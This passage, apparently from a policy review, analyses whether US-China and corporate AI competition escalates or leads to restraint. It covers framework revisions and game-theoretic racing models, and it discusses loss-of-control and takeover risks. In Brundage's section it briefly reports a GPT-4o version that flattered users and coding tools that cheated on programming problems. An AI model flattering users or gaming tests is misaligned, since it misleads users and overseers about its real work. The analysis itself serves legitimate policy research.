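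However, some of the people building Chinese AI talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described AGI as certain and only a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba was then investing 380 billion yuan (more than $50 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Lee expects Beijing to promote AI agents even while writing rules for them, because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead. A secret government programme might leave little public trace, although it would need a great many chips, which China is short of.

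Chinese scholars close to the government mostly criticise the idea of a race. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several of their views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that talk of an "AI race" weakens incentives for safety and increases mistrust. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes China and the United States' pursuit of technological superiority as a security dilemma. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. These are not official positions, and a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader not to race.

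On balance, China's leaders seem to be competing hard for economic strength and technological independence, and they show little sign of expecting one sudden, decisive victory. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race towards superintelligence if it comes to believe that the United States is doing so.

### Spending on computing power

American companies' capital spending grew far more clearly than any government's ambition. These are the plans that three of the largest investors gave at the start of each year:

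| Company | Plan for 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $100 billion | about $200 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | about $75 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | $115–135 billion |

Together the plans more than doubled, from about $240 billion to about $500 billion. The totals include non-AI spending, such as warehouses, but AI accounted for most of the growth. OpenAI and its partners had announced another project, Stargate, the day after Trump's inauguration, saying they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years.

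Ordinary demand can explain much of this. Amazon and Google rent computing power to other businesses, which wanted more than the two companies could supply. But at Meta, at least, expectations of superintelligence mattered too. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he saw a greater risk in building too slowly and missing superintelligence.

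A company can spend more on chips and still test its models as carefully as before. But in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, compared with several months for GPT-4, and that people involved blamed competition for the shorter testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

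A few days after that report, OpenAI replaced its 2023 safety framework with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which concentrates on three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It no longer includes persuasion, one of the four areas in the 2023 version. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" threshold it needs them during development too, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified them. For self-improvement, one sign of a Critical model is that it makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

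The new framework also came with an exception. If another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as critics quickly noticed, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said it would first do four things:

- confirm that the risks had really changed
- announce the adjustment publicly
- check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
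- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

The exception makes most sense for misuse, because strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm if a terrorist can already get the same help from a careless company's model. It makes less sense for loss of control, because each additional system adds its own danger. If two systems each have an independent 5 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 10 percent. OpenAI still has to be somewhat more careful than its rival, but the minimum level of caution now depends on the least careful developer.

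Anthropic went further in February 2026. In 2023 it had written that other companies' dangerous models would not justify releasing its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic had previously promised to follow some of them on its own.

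Anthropic's new policy addresses models that could, by automating research, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a powerful state. Anthropic itself commits only to running ambitious security projects, recording all critical development work, and publishing reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It does not guarantee that these measures will make the model safe enough.

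Anthropic gave a "collective action problem" as the reason for the change. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also admitted that it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model was dangerous, so the change was partly due to a gap in the science.

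Anthropic's revision is probably the best evidence from this period for the escalation view. A company founded to make AI safer weakened a promise because of what it expected its rivals to do. No new government forced the change, and Anthropic made it before any rival had done what it expected. Commercial pressure may have contributed, but it is difficult to separate from Anthropic's stated reason, because a company that lost its customers would also lose its influence over safety.

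Part of the same policy fits the restraint view. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. It also wants outside bodies to oversee every leading developer, and countries to harmonise their rules. A player in a coordination game would behave this way, but a company that wanted to race could make the same offer with little risk if it expected the condition never to be met. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

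### Where companies cooperated or held back

Rival developers did sometimes help each other with safety. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had designed and run on the other's models, after both had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic considered OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure.

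By checking each other's models, OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged information, the second of the four steps of cooperation, and each exposed itself to criticism from its main competitor. But the models were already on sale, so neither company delayed a release or revealed how it trained them. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its commercial terms but said it would still allow access for safety tests, so the companies evidently thought they could compete for customers and still check each other's models.

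Anthropic and OpenAI also kept some demanding safety commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. That July, OpenAI added safeguards to an AI agent that it treated as High risk for the same kinds of weapons.

Limiting the release of Mythos was a greater sacrifice, because Anthropic gave up sales to many customers who would have paid for the model. The company showed this restraint only weeks after loosening its policy. But the limit applied to the use of a finished model and did not stop Anthropic from developing the next one.

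### How dangerous experts thought the competition was

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may change their answers after reading each other's reasons. One risk was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states racing for an advantage release unsafe systems.

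The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 percent if governments and companies took no new measures, and at 7 percent if they took practical, cost-effective ones. A catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The damage threshold is much lower than the death threshold, since Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage.

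The fall from 16.6 to 7 percent, among the largest for any risk, suggests that the experts did not regard dangerous competition as inevitable. Saeri and colleagues caution that the risks with the highest ratings had the most room to fall, and that each expert may have imagined different measures. The experts also named race pressure and the advantages of moving first as causes of the most severe risks. They judged how much harm competition might do, but were not asked whether competitors would race harder or hold back as the stakes rose.

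## 2025 to 2026: the arguments for racing, deterring and agreeing

While governments and companies sped up, a small group of researchers and executives argued about what a state should do if AI could give its owner a decisive advantage. Some wanted the United States to race for it, some expected rivals to sabotage any state that tried, and some wanted both sides to agree not to try. Several critics doubted that the advantage would be decisive.

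### Racing for a lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before attacking it. In their version it has four premises:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its rivals do not can dominate them.
3. A state's security and prosperity therefore depend on who gets such an advantage.
4. A rival is already racing, or probably will.

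If all four are true, a state should avoid rules that slow its own developers and try to slow everyone else's.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays made this case most fully, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In an essay that October, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman quote his hope that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) says that Amodei argued for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips after DeepSeek released R1.

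Advocates of racing often add that a leader can use part of its lead for safety work. For this to work, the leader has to get well ahead and then be willing to slow down, and both are doubtful.

A small lead in AI may not be enough to dominate a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability, where a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival can also steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop a determined operation by a powerful state.

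Katzke and Futerman think better security would create a different problem. Spying on an American project would let China keep up, but if security prevented that, China would have a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. China might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to draw on.

The leader also has to be able to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. When tests show that the developer's AI is about to exceed what it can handle safely, the developer must pause. In a race it may be unable to, which would make the tests of little use. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it makes development twice as fast, researchers have half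 as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Advocates of racing reasonably reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and may soon get much of their help from such models, so slowing down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this but point out that better models won't do much to speed up legislation or an agreement that removes China's reason to start a preventive war.

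The fourth premise also looks weak, because there is little sign that China's leaders expect one decisive victory. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that an American race could make the premise true.

### Kreps's case for speed and openness

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends a fast race for a different reason. In the Perry World House collection, she argues that crises between great powers usually come from misreading a rival, and that the risk is greatest in the period before AGI, when governments know that powerful AI is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to it. She expects that period to last 15 to 30 years. If development went faster, and governments could see each other's test results and the size of each other's training runs, they would have less time and less reason to misjudge one another. Once built, AGI might also help them forecast how a rival would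 react to moves such as sanctions or a blockade.

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that states will be open about their progress. Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage, which is itself a prisoner's dilemma. The incentive to hide grows with the prize, so a government that expected a decisive advantage would be among the least likely to cooperate. Kreps wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first.

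Her main historical example supports the case for openness better than the case for speed. She notes that uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises from 1945 to 1962. But both countries were building weapons quickly during those years, and the American scare over Soviet missiles ended only when the United States learned how few missiles the Soviets had.

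### Deterring a rival's bid

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI with nuclear deterrence. It calls its idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with the only superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. No great power would wait for either to happen if it could stop a rival's project. It could start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, fire missiles at data centres. The paper concludes that each state would expect its rivals to stop any superintelligence project it started, and so would not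 start one.

Sabotage appeals to supporters of the restraint view because it requires no trust. The fear of losing, which normally drives a race, gives the trailing state a reason to hold the leader back. But sabotage has to be more reliable when the prize is larger. In a simple arms race, suppose that building a weapon costs 1 and a state that alone has it takes 2 from its rival. If the rival may sabotage the project, building is not worthwhile if sabotage succeeds more than half the time. If having the only weapon is worth 6, sabotage has to succeed more than 83 percent of the time to have the same effect.

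Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would reliably deter states from building superintelligence. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the plan assumes. Large data centres are easy to see, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that much of the progress comes from better algorithms and chips, which are not concentrated in a few buildings. If developers learn to train models across many small sites, there may eventually be no obvious target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. A government might also fire missiles at a data centre after wrongly concluding that its rival was training a dangerous model there.

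It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the red lines for AI development are unclear and that states could not monitor them. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that a state might not know who had sabotaged it, or might be unable to retaliate. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist and another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that drawing a precise line also has a drawback, because a rival can safely go right up to it.

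Timing may be the hardest problem, because a state would have to attack after it had good evidence of its rival's bid but before the bid succeeded. The sudden jump in capabilities that would make AI decisive would also leave very little time to notice the danger and stop it.

In reply to the critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argued that the incentive to threaten sabotage exists anyway. The essay describes a state whose AI scientists quickly invent new "superweapons" and perhaps undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. MIRI agrees that states would act in response. This is a good argument that rivals would want to stop such a project, but a weaker one that they could, or that the leader would expect them to succeed and give up in advance.

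MAIM could also lead to war. As developers improve their defences against hackers and saboteurs, missiles may become the only credible threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater nuclear risk. They see some value in deterrence as a way to gain time for safety research and negotiation.

### Agreeing not to race

Besides war and loss of control, Katzke and Futerman warn that the winning country might end up ruled by whoever operated its superintelligence. An AI that could defeat foreign armies could also help a company, a project leader or part of the security services carry out a coup. This is a problem for Amodei's argument, because a victory meant to protect democracy might end democracy in the United States.

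Katzke and Futerman conclude that two well-informed states would both refrain from racing if each trusted the other enough. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same, so even rough verification would be enough.

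The weak point is the victim's score of 0. Katzke and Futerman assume elsewhere that being at a rival's mercy is about the worst thing that can happen to a state, but here they score it only slightly below a race that might end in war or extinction. If the victim gets −50 instead, the required chance rises to 86 percent. An agreement would still be possible, but it would need much better verification.

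Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by starting with payoffs that an advocate of racing might choose and revising them step by step. The numbers are one state's payoffs and are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Both refrain | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
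| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third row, a state whose rival refrains does equally well whether or not it refrains too. Only the last row is a coordination game.

The risks they count include loss of control, misuse, preventive war, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that people fail to reverse in time. Even a perfect method of making AI follow its users' intentions would remove only some of these. The table counts the risks only when both states race. A state racing alone might be more careful, but it could still lose control of its AI. Including that risk would end the prisoner's dilemma sooner.

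The last step is more questionable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation could reduce the dangers and help states share safety research, but this partly assumes that states can find a workable agreement. In every row, a state whose rival races still does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They consider such certainty unrealistic, but advocates of racing fear that situation most.

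### Goldstein and Salib's case for a truce

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argue that the best time to call off a race is when it is close. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a lead of nine and a half miles might sensibly run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race, since each has a good chance of dying. Goldstein and Salib therefore thought both countries should have become more interested in a truce when DeepSeek seemed to have narrowed the gap between China and the United States.

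Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI has no finish line and that a lead may compound. A country whose AI was 5 percent better might gain an extra 5 percent of the world economy, while one with a 10 percent lead might gain 20 percent. They answer that, in that case, the first steps ahead are worth the least, and a close rival can cancel them by spending more too. This is right if the rival notices and responds in time, but if it is slow, an early lead could be very valuable because it makes a larger one possible.

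A close race makes a truce more valuable, but it may also make competitors more reckless if they fail to agree, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The Cold War offers some support for Goldstein and Salib's argument, since the Soviet Union refused to freeze its arsenal until it had nearly caught up.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) describes a possible truce. It argues that AI disarmament is hopeless because a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth. Copying a model costs almost nothing, however, so the country in the lead can erase its advantage by sharing. To stop each side from hiding a better model, the two countries would merge two of their leading laboratories and make the combined lab the best in the world. Each country would have its own version of the joint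 model and roughly half the computing power to run it.

Sharing a laboratory would reduce both the prize for winning the race and the harm from losing it. It would not necessarily slow development, so the danger of losing control of AI would depend on how careful the laboratory was. Each government would also need to know that the other was not hiding a better laboratory, although Goldstein and Salib think inspectors could concentrate on the best models. Katzke and Futerman propose that states forgo superintelligence and keep less powerful AI. Which plan is better depends partly on how many of AI's benefits require superintelligence.

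### Nuclear weapons and the size of the prize

In an essay in the Perry World House collection, James Fearon challenges the premise that all these arguments share. He argues that AI will not let one nuclear power conquer another, because a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion.

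To escape this danger, a state with AGI would have to destroy nearly all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Either plan would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. The enemy could respond with decoys, more submarines or missiles that change course at random. If missile defences became almost perfect, the enemy could still smuggle small bombs into the AGI state's cities.

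Fearon admits he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals and leaders, though he considers this fanciful. His countermeasures also take time to build, and some are alarming. For example, rivals could preserve deterrence by hiding nuclear bombs in each other's cities, but few people would consider that safe.

If Fearon is right, a country facing a nuclear rival has much less to gain militarily from winning the AI race, and much less to lose from coming second. The economic rewards remain, as does the danger that AI will help terrorists develop biological weapons. He thinks the United States and China may have a common interest in preventing this, as the superpowers did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. That favours restraint, though he takes no position on whether AI might escape human control.

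States could still behave as if AI were decisive. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than how close it is or what it can do. If China's leaders thought that American AI would soon leave them helpless, they might attack even though Fearon was right. Mueller compares this with Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders found the alternative unbearable.

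Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. AI companies have the opposite incentive, because dramatic claims attract investors. He also thinks China might be content to let the United States build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case the country that adopts AI best would benefit most, and rivals would have less reason to sabotage the leader.

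### Corner-cutting and the problem of inspection

Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, argues in the same collection that competition is already making AI less safe. Companies now test new models for less time. Brundage argues that if better methods were the reason, companies would also catch more faults before release. Yet OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding tools from Anthropic and others sometimes cheated on programming problems.

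These examples support the escalation view, although the pressure came mostly from commercial rivals. They don't show what governments would do if they expected a decisive military advantage. Brundage thinks countries also have an interest in escaping this competition, if they can do so without giving up too much. He wants common safety standards, independent checks, and penalties that could include cutting off a country's supply of advanced chips.

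Inspectors would have trouble telling military AI from civilian AI. Tristan Volpe and Jane Vaynman, who developed the theory of arms control with Coe, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same software can guide a delivery drone or a weapon, and both armies and businesses depend on it, so a thorough inspection would expose commercial secrets as well as military ones. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job, because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's military forces.

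Katzke and Futerman use earlier work by the same two scholars to argue that a ban on superintelligence would be easier to check than limits on AI in general. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, and no economy would yet depend on its product. They concede that this could change if developers learn to train such models across many smaller sites. Brundage suggests making countries account for how they use their chips, so that only a small amount of computing power remains unexplained.

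Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, or run them on special hardware and separate networks. The superpowers have made military technology more distinctive before. In the 1960s they deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s they kept the missiles, unlike the space rockets, in underground silos.

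Companies might join Vaynman and Volpe's cartel to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from important markets. The American chemical industry supported the treaty against chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost $600 million a year in sales. But the cartel would not limit how capable AI became, and Vaynman and Volpe say it could work only if cheating brought a small and short-lived advantage. That condition may hold between nuclear powers if Fearon is right. But a government that shared Aschenbrenner's expectations of superintelligence would have little reason to join.

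## 2025 to mid-2026: models that set the prize against the shared loss

The arguments for racing and for a truce both depend on whether the advantage of coming first is larger than the damage from a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model combined the two in a single number, enmity. Models from 2025 and 2026 separate them. In some, a large enough shared loss makes restraint possible, while in one the size of the loss makes no difference. These models have similar payoffs and differ mostly over what the rival will do.

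### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND consider two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and war.

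One country's average payoffs are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Races | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Racing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to the country's expected payoff, but racing also reduces that payoff by *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race; if it is smaller, the game is a coordination game.

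If the rival races, the country loses *c* whether or not it races too. Racing still brings the same gain, so it is always the country's best reply.

If *x* is 0.2, *A* is 100 and *B* is 20, the gain from racing is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The next table shows the results for two sizes of the shared loss, and then for a larger prize.

| | Both careful | Races alone | Careful alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
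| *A* = 100, *c* = 10 | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 |
| *A* = 100, *c* = 40 | 60 | 44 | −4 | 20 |
| *A* = 300, *c* = 40 | 160 | 204 | 36 | 120 |

With a shared loss of 10, each country does better to race whatever the other does. With a loss of 40, each does better to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. Raising the prize to 300 increases the gain from racing to 84, and both race again.

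When *c* is 40, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 24/40, or 60 percent. In general, the required chance is the gain from racing divided by the shared loss, so a country needs less trust in its rival when the danger is greater. A loss of 240 would lower the required chance to 10 percent.

If the winner could not dominate the loser, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect, *A* − *B* might be 30 instead of 80. The gain from racing would then fall to 9, so a shared loss of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable. That loss would also be enough if cutting corners barely helped, because with *x* at 0.45 the gain from racing for the original prize of 80 is only 4.

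Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the danger in the same way, which they list among the model's limitations. If one government puts the shared loss at 40 and the other puts it at 10, the second will race whatever the first does. The first, if it knows this, will race too, because that is its best reply. One government's lower estimate is therefore enough to start a race, so warnings that persuade only the other government may achieve very little.

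### Why larger stakes alone predict nothing

Multiplying every payoff by ten makes *A* 1,000, *B* 200 and *c* 400. The gain from racing becomes 240, which is still less than *c*, and each country still needs to be 60 percent confident in the other, so the choice does not change. A forecast that AI will matter ten times as much as people thought therefore supports neither the escalation view nor the restraint view, unless it raises the prize and the shared loss by different proportions.

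Real forecasts probably raise the prize and the shared loss by different amounts. A government that already expects extinction if things go wrong can hardly expect anything worse, but it can still imagine a larger prize. On the other hand, some costs of holding back, such as a year of lost sales, may stay the same while the other stakes grow, and would then matter less by comparison.

Some models' results follow largely from their assumptions about how much the prize and the shared loss count. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma between states from the assumption that they value relative capability over absolute safety, because a rival could dominate them soon while loss of control is a later danger. Some governments may well think this way, and if they do, the shared loss hardly affects their decisions and the dilemma follows almost automatically.

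### Racing in rounds

Countries can change course before AGI arrives, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race in rounds. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and if it doesn't, both countries choose again. Suppose each promises to be careful and threatens to race for good once it catches the other racing. A cheat then has one round in which to win before the rival responds. After that both race until the end, and both suffer the shared loss. Leaving aside any profits along the way, the threat works if

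(chance that AGI arrives in a given round) × (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*

With a gain of 24 and a shared loss of 10, the game played once is a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated game, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below about 42 percent. Since a round is in effect the time a rival takes to notice cheating and react, better monitoring makes rounds shorter and cheating less attractive. But the threat of retaliation weakens as AGI gets close, because a cheater may reach it before anyone can respond.

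Restraint is easier if careful development earns more than racing before AGI arrives, as it might if customers avoid unreliable products. If racing earns more, developers are more tempted to race.

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated play. Root starts from a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. The rivalry becomes less stable when Root adds repeated play, the prospect of "wonder weapons" or the possibility of preemptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

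### If nobody has to build it

In the RAND model, mutual restraint means that both countries develop AI carefully, but one still ends up second. A harsher defeat therefore increases the incentive to race, even against a careful rival. If *B* falls from 20 to 0, the gain from racing rises from 24 to 30.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the online essay of August 2026, allows both sides to build nothing at all. Each then gets 0 and has no defeat to fear. If one side builds alone, it gets *W* when its AI works and loses *D* when the AI escapes control. A side whose rival refrains should therefore refrain as well if the chance of losing control is above

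*W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay answers Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that AGI is nothing like nuclear weapons. A country can own a bomb without using it, but people who worry about AI safety think building AGI and setting it off are the same act. A country that keeps its promise therefore has nothing to retaliate with if the other side cheats and succeeds. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50 percent.

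Under the formula, Ash's figure holds only for someone who considers doom at most as bad as victory is good. But the formula doesn't resolve the worry about secret projects, and the essay concedes that verification is the hard part.

The essay also points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, which would make an agreement possible if they think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, though they might not. One reader commented that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing could see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. People who accept that gamble for themselves would tolerate far more risk than a cautious government would.

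### A leader who pauses and a laggard who races

The RAND countries start level. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, one of two states may be ahead, and each decides whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for safety. The model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything
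- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence *C*, where 1 equals the value of a safe win
- technological uncertainty σ

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races gains 0.15 in capability over a rival that pauses, but its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a state pauses and still wins, its AI is perfectly safe. They base the 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers, though the surveys asked about several different kinds of bad outcome.

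Roussel and colleagues identify four situations that can result. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they face a coordination game. In Safe Harmony, both pause whether or not they trust each other. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Their formulas give these boundaries for two equal states:

| Assumptions | Both race | Coordination game | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
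| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

A smaller prize makes a pause easier, as in the RAND model. Greater uncertainty (σ) helps even more. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But somebody always wins in their formula, so σ works more like the luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

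Now suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning. If only the laggard races, its chance rises to 38 percent. When *C* is 2, the laggard's average payoff is 0.12 from pausing and 0.21 from racing, so it races. The leader knows this but still gets more from pausing (0.51) than from racing (0.45), because it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely.

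With this gap, both states race if *C* is below about 1.4, only the laggard races between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause above 3.6. This partly supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that a close race is the best time for a truce, because equal states can agree to pause once *C* passes 1.6, at which point a laggard would still refuse. But above 3.6 the unequal states don't need to trust each other to pause, while equal states need that trust until *C* reaches 8.9.

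Roussel and colleagues present this as a case for a moratorium, but a "pause" in their model is milder than a moratorium because a pausing state remains in the race and may win it. They also cite a Future of Life Institute poll as evidence that fear of losing control is rising. In that poll, 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. Two of the researchers work at the institute. They give examples of government action too, but these stop in 2024, before President Trump revoked the Biden order that they count as evidence.

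### Tan's case that a bigger catastrophe does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. David Tan, a finance researcher, first circulated the paper in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. He looks at the end of a race, when two players could each deploy AGI and the only question is who goes first.

Deploying costs *I*. The AI works with probability π, and the player who deployed it then receives a share 1 − *S* of its value *V*, while the follower receives the share *S*. If the AI fails, each player loses *D*. Their average payoffs are:

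- leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The term (1 − π)*D* is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0) and the AI has an 80 percent chance of working. Deploying it lowers the leader's payoff by 10, a working AI raises that payoff by 30, and a catastrophe lowers both players' payoffs by 100. The leader then expects −6 and the follower −20, so each player wants to go first even though both expect to lose. If a catastrophe lowers payoffs by 1,000 instead, the leader expects −186 and the follower −200, so going first is still better by 14.

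In this example, a player will try to deploy first once the AI is worth more than 12.5, whatever the size of the catastrophe. With a catastrophe of 100, deploying is worthwhile only if the AI is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it rush to deploy something they expect to harm them. With a catastrophe of 1,000, the region stretches from 12.5 to 262.5. A greater shared loss here makes more of the deployments harmful on average, but it doesn't make anyone deploy earlier.

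Tan thinks this fits 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China sped up AI development while experts were warning about extinction. Those events fit other explanations just as well, including a large commercial prize and leaders who didn't believe the warnings.

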